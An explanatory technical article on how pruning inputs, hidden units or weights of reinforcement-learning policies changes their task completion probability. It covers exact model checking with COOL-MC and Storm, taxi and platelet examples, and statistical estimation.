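# Effects of pruning individual neurons on task completion in reinforcement learning policies

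## What does it mean to prune a neuron in a reinforcement learning policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. In much current work, the policy is computed by a neural network that takes in a list of numbers describing the situation and outputs a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Pruning means setting some of the network's connections to zero, usually after training. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller. Researchers also prune them to find out what a policy depends on, by removing one part, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring how often the policy still completes its task.

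Pruning a neuron can mean different things in different papers. One experiment may disconnect an input, such as a fuel reading, from the network, while another may switch off a single unit in a hidden layer.

### The task and the network

The standard formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, including one starting state, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Each state is a list of $d$ features, $s = (f_1, \dots, f_d)$, each a single number such as a fuel level.

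Much of the evidence on single features comes from pruning studies by Dennis Gross and co-workers. These studies use memoryless, deterministic policies, which always choose the same action for the same features. Once such a policy makes every choice, only chance determines which state comes next, and the decision process becomes what researchers call the induced Markov chain.

A small taxi simulation recurs in this work. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, included it among the test tasks for a tool that connects reinforcement learning with software for computing probabilities in such models. The taxi must pick up passengers and take them to their destinations without running out of fuel. It has six actions: north, east, south, west, pick up and drop. Its state has ten features:

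- the taxi's own x and y coordinates
- the x and y coordinates of the passenger's location
- the x and y coordinates of the passenger's destination
- the fuel level
- a flag for whether a passenger is on board
- the number of jobs done
- a flag named "done"

Gross (2026) gives the fullest account of the rules in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, where the same task is called Transporter. The taxi moves on a five-by-five grid. Every action outside the gas station uses one unit of fuel, leaving the station refills the tank to ten units, and an empty tank ends the episode. One job from the starting position uses a full tank, so completing the usual two jobs requires refueling at least twice. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that the first passenger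 always has the same pick-up point and destination, while later jobs draw on four locations at random. This difference matters for any pruning result. During training, the taxi receives no penalty for a successful drop-off, a penalty of 21 for a pick-up, and a penalty of 21 plus its distance to where it must go next for any other step.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes an older taxi task that ends as soon as one passenger reaches the destination. It observes that while the taxi is on its way to collect the passenger, the destination doesn't affect where to drive or when to pick up. This partly carries over to the newer version, though with a limited tank the destination may matter, since a long trip ahead can be a reason to refuel first. A feature can therefore be irrelevant to the taxi's decisions in one part of an episode and decisive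 in the next.

The network that computes the policy works in layers. In the notation that Gross uses, a network with $k$ layers computes

$$h_0 = s, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{relu}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i) \ \text{ for } 0 < i < k, \qquad N(s) = W_k h_{k-1} + b_k .$$

Each $W_i$ is a matrix of weights (connection strengths), and each $b_i$ is a list of constants called biases. Relu replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. $N(s)$ contains one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the largest score. If the rules forbid that action in the current state, COOL-MC uses the first permitted action in alphabetical order instead.

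The entries of $h_0$ are the input neurons, one for each feature. The entries of $h_1$ to $h_{k-1}$ are the hidden units. A hidden unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of all the features, and a unit in a later layer receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which already combine features. The taxi policies that Gross and colleagues trained had four layers and 512 neurons per layer. With ten features, $W_1$ has 5,120 weights, 512 for each feature.

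### Three operations under one name

Cutting every connection that leaves an input neuron is feature pruning. The weights that carry feature $f_i$ into the network form column $i$ of the first matrix, and the operation sets that column to zero:

$$(W_1)_{ji} = 0 \quad \text{for all } j .$$

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives the formula in this form. It builds on *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024), which describes the same operation in words but reverses the two indices in the formula, so they do not fit the matrix shapes it defines. Code based on that formula alone would zero a row of $W_1$ instead of a column, cutting all inputs to a hidden unit.

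Silencing a hidden unit means holding its activation at zero in every state. For unit $m$ of layer $\ell$,

$$(h_\ell)_m = 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad (W_{\ell+1})_{jm} = 0 \ \text{ for all } j .$$

Zeroing only a unit's incoming weights does not fully prune it, because the unit still outputs the constant $\mathrm{relu}((b_\ell)_m)$ unless the bias is also zeroed. Researchers more often call the removal of a unit ablation, a term that Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, trace to neuroscience, where it means cutting away parts of a brain to determine their function. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) defines ablating a unit as clamping its activity to a fixed value, and uses zero in its experiments. Ablation can also remove many units at once. *How Do You Act?* (2020), a study of reinforcement learning agents on control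 tasks, removed hidden units in blocks of 120, or 30% of a layer.

The remaining operation deletes a fraction of the individual weights, wherever in the layer they happen to sit:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow M \odot W_\ell .$$

Here $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as $W_\ell$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Pruning by size places the zeros on the fraction $p$ of weights with the smallest absolute values, while random pruning places them at random. Gross and Spieker applied both methods, along with feature pruning, to the taxi policy.

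Formally, all of these are masks that set some weights to zero. Feature pruning zeroes one column in the first layer, and silencing a hidden unit zeroes one column in a later layer. What an experimenter can learn depends on which weights are zeroed. Of the 5,120 first-layer weights, feature pruning removes the 512 that belong to one feature. Pruning a tenth of the layer at random also removes 512, but it spreads the loss over ten features and usually leaves each with most of its connections. From random pruning, an experimenter can learn how many weights the policy can spare, but very little about how it uses features such as fuel or destination.

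Published descriptions do not always distinguish pruned neurons from pruned connections. In the 2024 paper, Gross and Spieker report a taxi result with "around 42% of neurons pruned", but their graph plots the percentage of pruned connections. A reader who took the sentence literally would think almost half the neurons had been removed.

### Cutting an input is the same as feeding it a zero

Feature pruning sounds like taking a piece of information away. What the network experiences is more specific. Let $w_m$ be column $m$ of $W_1$, let $\tilde W_1$ be $W_1$ with column $i$ set to zero, and let $\tilde s$ be the state $s$ with $f_i$ replaced by zero. Then

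$$\tilde W_1 s + b_1 = \sum_{m \neq i} f_m w_m + f_i \cdot 0 + b_1 = \sum_{m \neq i} f_m w_m + b_1 ,$$

$$W_1 \tilde s + b_1 = \sum_{m \neq i} f_m w_m + 0 \cdot w_i + b_1 = \sum_{m \neq i} f_m w_m + b_1 .$$

Zeroing an input feature's outgoing weights has the same effect as setting that feature to zero in the input. The first hidden layer receives the same weighted inputs in both cases, so every later layer computes the same values and the policy picks the same action in every state. An experimenter can therefore get the effect of pruning a feature without changing any weights.

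Pruning an input fixes the value the network receives at zero but doesn't change the environment. If the fuel input is pruned, the taxi still uses fuel and the episode still ends when the tank is empty. Zero also has a meaning for each feature: an empty tank for the fuel level, an empty cab for the on-board flag, and the first job for the job count. A taxi policy with its fuel input pruned is therefore like a driver whose gauge is stuck at "empty" rather than one without a gauge, and fixing the input at some other level might lead to different driving. If a program rescales the features before the network receives them, zero stands for whatever raw value is rescaled to zero.

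Pruning a feature changes nothing in states where the feature is already zero. For example, the job count is zero until the taxi delivers its first passenger, so pruning that input cannot change any decision during the first job, even if the policy relies on it heavily later.

The equivalence also makes feature pruning an extreme case of an operation that COOL-MC already had, which Gross and colleagues call feature remapping. Remapping translates a feature's values before they reach the policy, for example by presenting every fuel level from six to ten as a six. Feature pruning turns every value into zero. The equivalence also weakens a contrast that Gross draws in the sepsis paper between feature pruning, which alters the weights, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among situations and leaves the weights intact. Since overwriting an input has the same effect as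 pruning its weights, the main difference between the two methods is which values the network gets in place of the true ones.

### Which neuron?

When a study reports on a neuron tied to a feature, it may well mean an input neuron. In their 2025 paper, Gross and Spieker prune the outgoing connections of what they call "feature neurons". They also rank the importance of neurons throughout the network, including hidden ones, but they prune only feature neurons to check the ranking. In the weight-space paper, by contrast, Gross uses "neurons" only for entries of the hidden layers. Gross suggests disabling one that sends the taxi to the gas station while it carries a passenger, but leaves that experiment to future work.

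Evidence about inputs does not transfer to hidden units, and a network small enough to work through by hand shows why. Gross gives a recipe for building rules out of relu units, and it can express a rule such as "if there are at least four units of fuel and a passenger is on board, drive on". Three units in the first hidden layer compute

$$a_1 = \mathrm{relu}(\mathit{fuel} - 3), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{relu}(\mathit{fuel} - 4), \qquad a_3 = \mathrm{relu}(\mathit{on\_board}) .$$

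The difference $a_1 - a_2$ is 1 when fuel is four or more and 0 otherwise. A unit in the second layer, $r = \mathrm{relu}(a_1 - a_2 + a_3 - 1)$, is 1 exactly when both conditions hold. A large weight connects this unit to the score for driving on.

Removing the fuel input makes $a_1$ and $a_2$ zero in every state, so the rule never applies, just as if the tank were empty. Silencing $a_1$ also stops the rule from ever applying. Silencing $a_2$ makes the rule fire strongly in an empty taxi with a full tank, where $r$ becomes $7 + 0 - 1 = 6$ instead of 0. This removes a unit that responds only to fuel, yet it makes the network's behaviour more sensitive to fuel. Silencing $r$ would switch off this rule without affecting any other rule that used $a_1$ and $a_2$.

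Even in a hand-built network, where each first-layer unit handles one feature, removing "the fuel neuron" can mean at least three things, with different results. In a trained network, a first-layer unit generally has nonzero weights from all ten features, and several units may carry overlapping information about the same feature. Each feature enters the network only through its input neuron, but it is seldom used by only one hidden unit.

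### Pruning to shrink a network and pruning to understand it

Gross and Spieker propose their 2024 method both for removing connections that a policy doesn't need and for finding which connections and features its safe behaviour depends on. Both uses can involve setting the same weights to zero, but they differ in what is done next.

When the goal is a smaller network that performs well, it makes sense to train further if performance drops after pruning, so that the remaining weights can compensate for the lost ones. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) distinguishes pruning a fixed set of weights from pruning interleaved with training because its theorem covers only the former. The theorem states that deleting weights cannot worsen a certified bound on how much disturbances can harm a policy.

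Retraining a pruned network makes it unsuitable for testing what the original policy used. Suppose the taxi policy fails once its fuel input is removed. With more training, the network might learn to pass the gas station on every job, regardless of how much fuel is in the tank, and complete both jobs again. This would show that some policy can complete the task without a fuel reading, but not whether the original policy relied on one, because retraining changed the weights. The comparison must be between the trained network and the same network with the chosen connections set to zero and every other weight unchanged.

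## How is the change in the chance of finishing a task measured?

The most direct way to compare a trained network with its pruned copy is to compare their task completion probabilities. This is the probability that the policy, from its starting state, eventually reaches a state in which the task is done. Software can calculate it from a complete model of the environment. Without such a model, the experimenter can only estimate it by running many episodes and measuring the fraction that succeed.

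Gross and co-workers calculate the change in the chance of finishing a task using their tool COOL-MC, which turns a trained network and its environment into a mathematical model. COOL-MC passes this model to Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that a precisely stated property of the model holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on a children's board game.

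### From a policy to a probability

Gross sets out the procedure as an algorithm in the sepsis paper. With pruning added, it has five steps:

1. Begin in the starting state, feed its features to the network and read off the chosen action.
2. Look up in the environment model which states can follow that action, and with what probabilities. Add those states and transitions to the chain. Ignore the successors of all other actions.
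3. Do the same for every newly added state until no new ones turn up. States that already settle the question, such as one in which both taxi jobs are done, need no successors.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for the probability of reaching the goal.
5. Set the chosen connections to zero, repeat the first four steps with the pruned network, and compare the two probabilities.

The first three steps produce the induced Markov chain. If $Tr(s, a, s')$ is the environment's probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the chain's transition probabilities are

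$$P_\pi(s, s') = Tr(s, \pi(s), s') .$$

Pruning changes only $\pi$, the choice of action.

The chain can be much smaller than the environment model. The full taxi model has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, but the chain for one policy that Gross and colleagues trained has only 252 states and 507 transitions. COOL-MC built it in about five seconds, and Storm's solving time rounded to zero.

For the fourth step, let $T$ be the set of goal states and $x_s$ the probability of reaching $T$ from state $s$. Then

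$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T, \\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } T, \\ \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s, s')\, x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the last line, the chance of success from a state is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. The middle line sets dead ends to zero because a dead end that leads only to itself would otherwise have the equation $x_s = x_s$, which any number satisfies. The remaining equations take the form $x = Ax + b$, where $A$ holds the transition probabilities among the undecided states and $b$ holds each one's probability of moving directly to the goal. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states the standard theorem that this system has exactly one solution. The value of $x$ in the starting state is the task completion probability.

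Researchers in this field call such results exact, meaning free of sampling error. A small numerical error remains because Storm stops once it reaches a set precision, by default $10^{-6}$. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, the computed chance of winning their board game dropped from 0.631 to 0.582. At the default setting, the error is far too small to matter for any pruning result.

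### Choosing what to compute

Experimenters state the property in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about how likely a sequence of events is. Most pruning studies need only two of its operators. The *eventually* operator, written $\Diamond$, covers every run in which a condition holds at some point, so the probability that the taxi completes two jobs is

$$P(\Diamond\, \mathit{jobs\_done} = 2) .$$

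The *until* operator, written $U$, adds a condition on the way there. A run fulfils $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ if $\psi$ holds in some state and $\varphi$ holds in every state before it. Gross uses it for a taxi that should never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

$$P(\neg(\mathit{passenger} \wedge \mathit{fuel} < 4)\ U\ \mathit{jobs\_done} = 2) .$$

"Eventually" is the special case of "until" with no condition on the way.

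A policy can do perfectly on one query and fail another completely. Gross had language models write the weights of six taxi networks instead of training the networks. All six completed two jobs with probability 1, but the probability of also keeping the fuel reserve was 1 for four networks and 0 for the other two. When Gross checked the same six networks on three jobs, two had no chance of completing the third. A finding that pruning "had no effect" therefore applies only to the query the experimenter ran. Whether a rise or a fall in probability counts as damage also depends on the query. In a study of platelet inventories, Gross and colleagues propose measuring the effect of feature pruning by the probability of a stockout, where a rise would indicate damage.

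### A fork, a lamp and two doors

A small example shows the whole calculation. An agent stands at a fork with a left door and a right door. A lamp $L$ shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The left door is correct when $L = 0$, and the right door is correct when $L = 1$. The correct door leads to the goal with probability 0.9. Otherwise it leads back to the fork, where the lamp is reset at random. The wrong door leads to a pit with no way out.

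The policy has one input, the lamp, and two units that also serve as the scores of the two actions:

$$\mathit{left} = \mathrm{relu}(1 - L), \qquad \mathit{right} = \mathrm{relu}(L) .$$

The agent takes the door with the higher score, and in a tie it goes left. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the chances of success at the fork when the lamp shows 0 and 1, and let $p = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + x_1)$ be the chance of success before the lamp shows either value.

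The intact network always picks the correct door, and a failed attempt only leads to another attempt, so $x_0 = x_1 = 0.9 + 0.1p$. This gives $p = 0.9 + 0.1p$, so $p = 1$.

With the lamp input cut, the network receives a zero every time. The left score is always 1, the right score is always 0, and the agent always goes left. That is correct when the lamp shows 0 and fatal when it shows 1, so $x_0 = 0.9 + 0.1p$ and $x_1 = 0$:

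$$p = 0.5\,(0.9 + 0.1p), \qquad p = \frac{0.45}{0.95} \approx 0.474 .$$

The result is slightly above 0.45, the chance of reaching the goal on the first attempt, because the agent sometimes returns to the fork and tries again.

Removing the "right" unit also gives 0.474. When the lamp shows 1, both scores are zero, and the tie sends the agent left into the pit. Removing the "left" unit changes nothing. When the lamp shows 0, both scores are zero, and the tie sends the agent left through the correct door. If ties went right instead, the results for the two units would swap. The units are mirror images, so the entire difference between 1 and 0.474 comes from the tie-breaking rule, which is not part of the network. COOL-MC's rule for forbidden actions can have a similar effect. If a pruned taxi network picks an action that the current state doesn't allow, the measured probability depends partly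 on the alphabetical order of the permitted actions.

### Why the old chain cannot be reused

The chain has to be rebuilt after pruning, because the pruned policy may reach states that the intact policy never does. In the lamp example, the intact policy's chain consists of the start, the two fork states and the goal. It has no pit, because the intact policy never falls into one. Solving the equations on that chain would therefore give a completion probability of 1 again, however the network was pruned.

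The old chain does contain part of the answer. Let $D$ be the set of states in which the pruned network chooses a different action from the intact one. Until the first visit to $D$, both policies behave identically, so the pruned policy's chance of success splits into two terms:

$$P_{\text{pruned}}(\Diamond\, \mathit{goal}) = P_{\text{intact}}(\neg D\ U\ \mathit{goal}) + P_{\text{pruned}}(\text{visit } D \text{ first, then reach the goal}) .$$

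An until query on the old chain gives the first term. With the lamp input cut, $D$ is the fork with the lamp at 1. The first term is then 0.474, and the second is zero because the policy can't finish the task after its first changed decision. In a richer task, a policy may recover from a changed decision. A taxi that drives past the gas station once may reach positions and fuel levels that the intact policy never produced. Whether it still finishes depends on what it does there, so COOL-MC must query the pruned network in those states. In a study of bridge maintenance, Gross and colleagues coarsen a policy's inputs instead of zeroing them, and they also reconstruct the chain on the original environment model and run the query again.

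For the same reason, counting changed decisions is a poor substitute for the completion probability. Gross compared the actions of the taxi networks that the language models had written with the optimal actions in every undecided state of the environment model. Two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their errors were in states where they did no harm. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states, but its probability of meeting the fuel-reserve requirement was 0. Pruning can likewise change a network's action in many states without lowering its chance of finishing the task, or change it in a single state and make the network fail every time.

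### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce stochastic policies, which assign a probability to each action and draw one. The chain can absorb this second source of chance. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, expand every action that the policy might take and weight its transitions by the policy's own probabilities:

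$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Tr(s, a, s') .$$

In their example, an agent in state A goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to state C with probability 0.8, and going down leads there with probability 0.4. The chain therefore moves from A to C with probability $0.3 \cdot 0.8 + 0.7 \cdot 0.4 = 0.52$. Storm then solves the resulting equations as before.

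COOL-MC originally followed only the most probable action in each state. For a policy trained on a version of the game Crazy Climber, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the full calculation gave 1. The full calculation covered 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

The choice of method affects pruning results too. Suppose the agent at the fork draws a door at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, a common rule known as softmax. The completion probabilities become:

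| Network | Always takes the higher score | Draws a door by softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.710 |
| Lamp input cut | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| "Right" unit removed | 0.474 | 0.590 |
| "Left" unit removed | 1 | 0.590 |

Under softmax there are no ties to break, and the two units are equally important. Pruning changes a deterministic policy's action only when it changes which score is highest, whereas any change in the gap between two scores alters a stochastic policy's action probabilities. If an experimenter prunes a stochastic policy but tests it by always taking the most probable action, the result describes a different policy from the one that training produced.

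### Estimating the probability by simulation

When no one has a model that Storm can check, the experimenter runs $n$ episodes and reports the share that succeed. If the true probability is $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With 100 episodes and a success rate near one half, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies in simulation, gives the same figure, and about 6 points for a success rate near 0.9. With ten episodes, the margins are about 30 and 19 points, respectively.

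Even a policy that succeeds in every trial may have a true success rate below 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials the true rate could be as low as 83.2% at the same level of confidence. With 100 successes in 100 trials, the lower limit is about 96.4%. Simulation alone cannot establish that a pruned policy completes its task with probability 1.

Comparing two policies takes more episodes than measuring one. To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it is real, each policy needs about

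$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

episodes. For 0.99 against 0.98, this comes to about 2,300 per policy. Gross and Spieker report a change of just this size for one of their pruned policies, which 100 episodes would almost certainly have missed. For 0.6 against 0.7, *Physical AI* puts the requirement at about 356. A fall from 1 to 0.474, as in the lamp example, would be obvious after 20 episodes.

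Thousands of episodes may take minutes in a fast simulator and months on a physical robot. Pairing episodes can reduce the number needed. The experimenter starts the intact and the pruned policy from the same situation, with the same random numbers, and applies McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, reports that 57 matched pairs, including those in which both policies have the same outcome, can be enough to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by twenty percentage points. Pairing suits pruning especially well because, if the simulator uses the same random numbers for both runs, they stay identical until pruning changes a decision. A removal that changes no decisions therefore produces no pairs with different outcomes.

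Scoring partial progress reduces the number of trials further. The same survey cites a case in which establishing a gap took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops tests for such scores that let the experimenter stop as soon as there is enough evidence. However, a progress score does not measure completion. A taxi that drives both passengers almost to their destinations would score well without delivering either of them.

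If an experimenter prunes ten features and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% even when none of the features matters, assuming the tests are independent. Simulated episodes also have to stop at some point, so they measure whether a policy finishes within a set number of steps, and a slow policy can look like a failing one. The linear equations avoid this second problem because they give zero only to states from which the goal can't be reached.

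The two approaches can be combined. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which simulates a formal environment model and queries the network for each action. This avoids storing the whole chain but reintroduces sampling error. Random pruning can also introduce sampling error into an exact study. Gross and Spieker drew ten samples when they removed weights at random. Storm could compute the probability for each pruned network without sampling error, but the average over the ten samples was still an estimate.

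### Return and completion probability

Many studies of pruned policies report the return, which is the total reward of an episode, instead of the probability of completing the task. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that the expected return equals this probability if an episode earns 1 for fulfilling the task and 0 otherwise.

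Most rewards are less simple. The taxi's training reward penalises every step except a successful drop-off, so an episode that ends early because the taxi runs out of fuel can have a smaller total penalty than one in which it completes both jobs. Pruning could therefore raise the taxi's average return while making it run out of fuel more often. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem with rewards for fulfilling a task by a large margin, where a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin but sometimes fails can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin.

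Discounting separates the two measures further. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually multiply a reward received after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for finishing, a policy that always finishes after 100 steps has a discounted return of about 0.37, while one that finishes after 10 steps in half its episodes and never in the rest has about 0.45. *DeepLTL* (2024) gives an example in which maximising the discounted return leads to an action that fails one time in a hundred, even though a safer action is available. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) notes that no discounted reward can exactly represent the goal of reaching a state, though the gap becomes negligible as the discount factor approaches 1.

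The completion probability doesn't measure how long a policy takes or what penalties it incurs. Suppose the wrong door at the fork led back to the fork instead of into a pit. The intact policy and the policy without a lamp input would then both reach the goal with probability 1, but the intact policy would need $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$ attempts on average, and the pruned one $1/0.45 \approx 2.2$. With a penalty of 1 per attempt, the return would reflect this doubling. An experimenter with a model can measure both the completion probability and the return, since Storm also computes expected rewards and the probability of success within a fixed budget. In the board game, Volk and colleagues found that the average length of a game ranged from 20.9 to 22.3 rounds depending on the players' strategy.

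### What exact checking requires

Exact checking works only for some policies and environments. In the sepsis paper, Gross lists several conditions for COOL-MC. The actions must be discrete, so a continuous quantity such as a drug dose must first be divided into levels. The policy must have no memory, because the chain assigns one rule for choosing actions to each state. An experimenter can work around this by adding the relevant history to the state as extra features, but each added feature multiplies the number of states.

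That number is often the limiting factor. Gross and colleagues tested a task in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a ten-by-ten grid, the full model had more than 118 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on their laptop. The chain for one trained policy had 29 million transitions and fit in memory, though building it took 52 minutes. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, COOL-MC built a chain of almost three million states in under two hours, but the check then failed. Each pruned network needs its own chain, so testing ten features requires eleven chains, including one for the unpruned network.

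Calculating the chance that a policy finishes a task requires, above all, knowing the environment's transition probabilities. In a designed game they follow from the rules, but for a robot or a patient they are estimates, and errors in them can affect the result more than the policy's choices do. Volk and colleagues let each face of the die in the board game have a probability anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning, 0.63 with a fair die, then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. When an intact and a pruned policy are checked on the same flawed model, some of the model's errors may cancel in the comparison, but they may not if pruning sends the policy into states that the model describes badly.

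## Which inputs did the tested policies need to finish their tasks?

Few researchers have removed a named input from a trained policy and recomputed its chance of success. Taxi policies are the best studied. One still completes both jobs without the x coordinate of the passenger's pick-up point. Another, from a later study, fails most or all of the time after losing groups of inputs that include the destination or the fuel level.

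### One input in each of five environments

In 2024, Gross and Spieker introduced VERINTER, short for "verify and interpret". The method prunes a policy and has Storm recompute the probability of interest. They trained policies in five environments with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future reward of each action, and they published one single-input result for each environment:

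| Environment | Probability of | Input removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | finishing two jobs | x coordinate of the passenger's location | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | crossing the road | `px_0` | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | not falling | `px_1` | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance | not colliding | the agent's own x coordinate | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | not going bankrupt | selling price | 1 | 1 |

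Only the Taxi and Freeway rows measure whether a policy finishes something. The other three measure whether it avoids a mishap.

The clearest damage is in Avoidance, where an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles and the episode ends at the first collision. Without the agent's x coordinate, the network still receives its y coordinate and the positions of both obstacles, but it chooses every move as if the agent were in column zero. The measurement's label includes the number 100, which probably means 100 steps. If so, and assuming the risk is the same at every step, the chance of a collision per step rises from about 0.4% to 1.4%. It's hard to say how much skill the policy lost, because there is no figure for an agent moving at random. If such an agent also survived a quarter of the time, then losing the x coordinate made the policy no better than moving at random.

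The drop in Freeway is much smaller. The input's name suggests that it is a single pixel of the game's image. Both probabilities are rounded to two decimals, so the true drop could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two percentage points. The probability before pruning also differs slightly from the paper's text, where Gross and Spieker describe a policy that crosses safely 100% of the time.

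The Crazy Climber row has a more serious problem. In this game the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above, and Gross and Spieker write that their policy avoids falls. Yet their table gives the probability of *not* falling as 0, both before and after pruning. Perhaps the zeros are the probability of falling. In their 2022 paper on COOL-MC, Gross and colleagues tested a Crazy Climber policy and also got 0, for the probability that a condition called "done" holds within 15 steps. If "done" marks the end of the game, that query measured failure, and the 2024 table may have kept the same kind of query under a label that means the opposite. In that case the policy never falls, with or without the pixel. If the label is right, the policy always falls, so pruning could not have made it worse and the result provides no evidence about whether the policy needs the pixel.

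In Stock Market, the policy may not need the selling price if it has the buying price. Gross describes the two as rising and falling together, so a network that receives one could infer the other. The query is also easy to satisfy, since a trader who never buys anything keeps the starting capital and can't go bankrupt. Gross later used a harder query for the same market, the probability of reaching a capital of 50, and a policy might well need the selling price for that.

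In the only published test of a location input, the taxi policy finished two jobs with probability 1 without the x coordinate of the passenger's pick-up point. The taxi can apparently find its second passenger without that coordinate, although the environment draws the second pick-up point at random from four locations. The y coordinate may be enough to tell the four apart. Gross and Spieker (2025) argue that the passenger's location is irrelevant for the first job, which always starts and ends at the same places, but becomes relevant for later ones. That sounds reasonable for the location as a whole, but the test does not support it.

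Gross and Spieker give no reason for their choice of inputs. The taxi policy has ten inputs and the stock-trading policy has five, so even in these small environments, most inputs have no published result. The table cannot show which input a policy needs most, or whether a policy that finishes its task without one input would also finish without another.

### All eight inputs of a platelet policy

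Gross tested every input separately for a sepsis treatment policy and, in the platelet study, for a policy that places orders for a blood bank. Platelets last only about five days. The platelet policy receives eight numbers: the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups, the size of the pending order, and a marker for whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. Under this policy, the blood bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps with probability 0.029.

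Gross removed each input in turn and recalculated the probability of running out. The stock levels of the two freshest age groups, with five and four days of shelf life left, had by far the largest influence, and removing either made running out more likely. The day of the week mattered much less, even though average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values, also ranked the stock levels first. Gross plots relative changes, so a doubling would mean a rise from 2.9% to 5.8%.

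Cutting the input for the freshest stock made shortages more common, which is odd. The cut sets that input to zero, and a sensible buyer with no fresh platelets would order more, which should make shortages rarer. The policy may have learned a less sensible rule, but the cause could also lie outside the network. The blood bank can hold 30 units, and the environment forbids orders that would exceed this limit. COOL-MC's alphabetical rule for forbidden actions would replace such an order with one for zero units. The pruned policy could therefore place orders that are too large and receive nothing. Counting the replaced orders would show whether this happened. If it happened often, the size of the effect would depend partly on the names of the actions.

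### Removing weights instead of inputs

Gross and Spieker also pruned increasing fractions of the taxi policy's first-layer weights, either smallest first or at random, and tracked the probabilities of three taxi events. The policy kept its original performance through more pruning with the smallest-first method. Random pruning quickly hurt its performance, which they attribute to the loss of crucial connections.

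This suggests that a sizeable share of the input connections do little for the task. A weight's size is only a rough guide to which ones, because a connection's effect depends on the weight multiplied by the feature's value. The fuel level goes up to 10 and the on-board flag only to 1. A weight of 0.1 on the fuel level can therefore shift a hidden unit's input by 1, twice as much as a weight of 0.5 on the flag, but pruning by size would remove the fuel connection first.

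To compare layers, Gross and Spieker also pruned each one to varying degrees and measured the probability of finishing two jobs, as well as the probability of picking up a passenger and then visiting the gas station. They found no consistent pattern, and neither early nor late layers were generally more important.

The probability of finishing two jobs rose slightly when around 42% of the first layer's connections had been removed, but this doesn't support Gross and Spieker's suggestion that pruning could improve safety. They report that the unpruned taxi policy already finishes two jobs with probability 1, so pruning can't raise it. If the graph shows the same policy, the rise must be a partial recovery after removing somewhat fewer connections had lowered the probability.

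Silencing a second unit can easily undo a mistake caused by silencing the first. In the hand-built rule for driving on with a passenger, silencing one of the two fuel units makes the rule fire in an empty taxi with a full tank. Silencing the other fuel unit as well stops this, but the network is still worse than the original because the rule now never fires.

### How a co-activation graph ranks the taxi's inputs

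Gross and Spieker (2025) wanted to find a policy's important neurons before pruning any. They adapted co-activation graphs, which other researchers had developed for networks that classify data. A co-activation graph links neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

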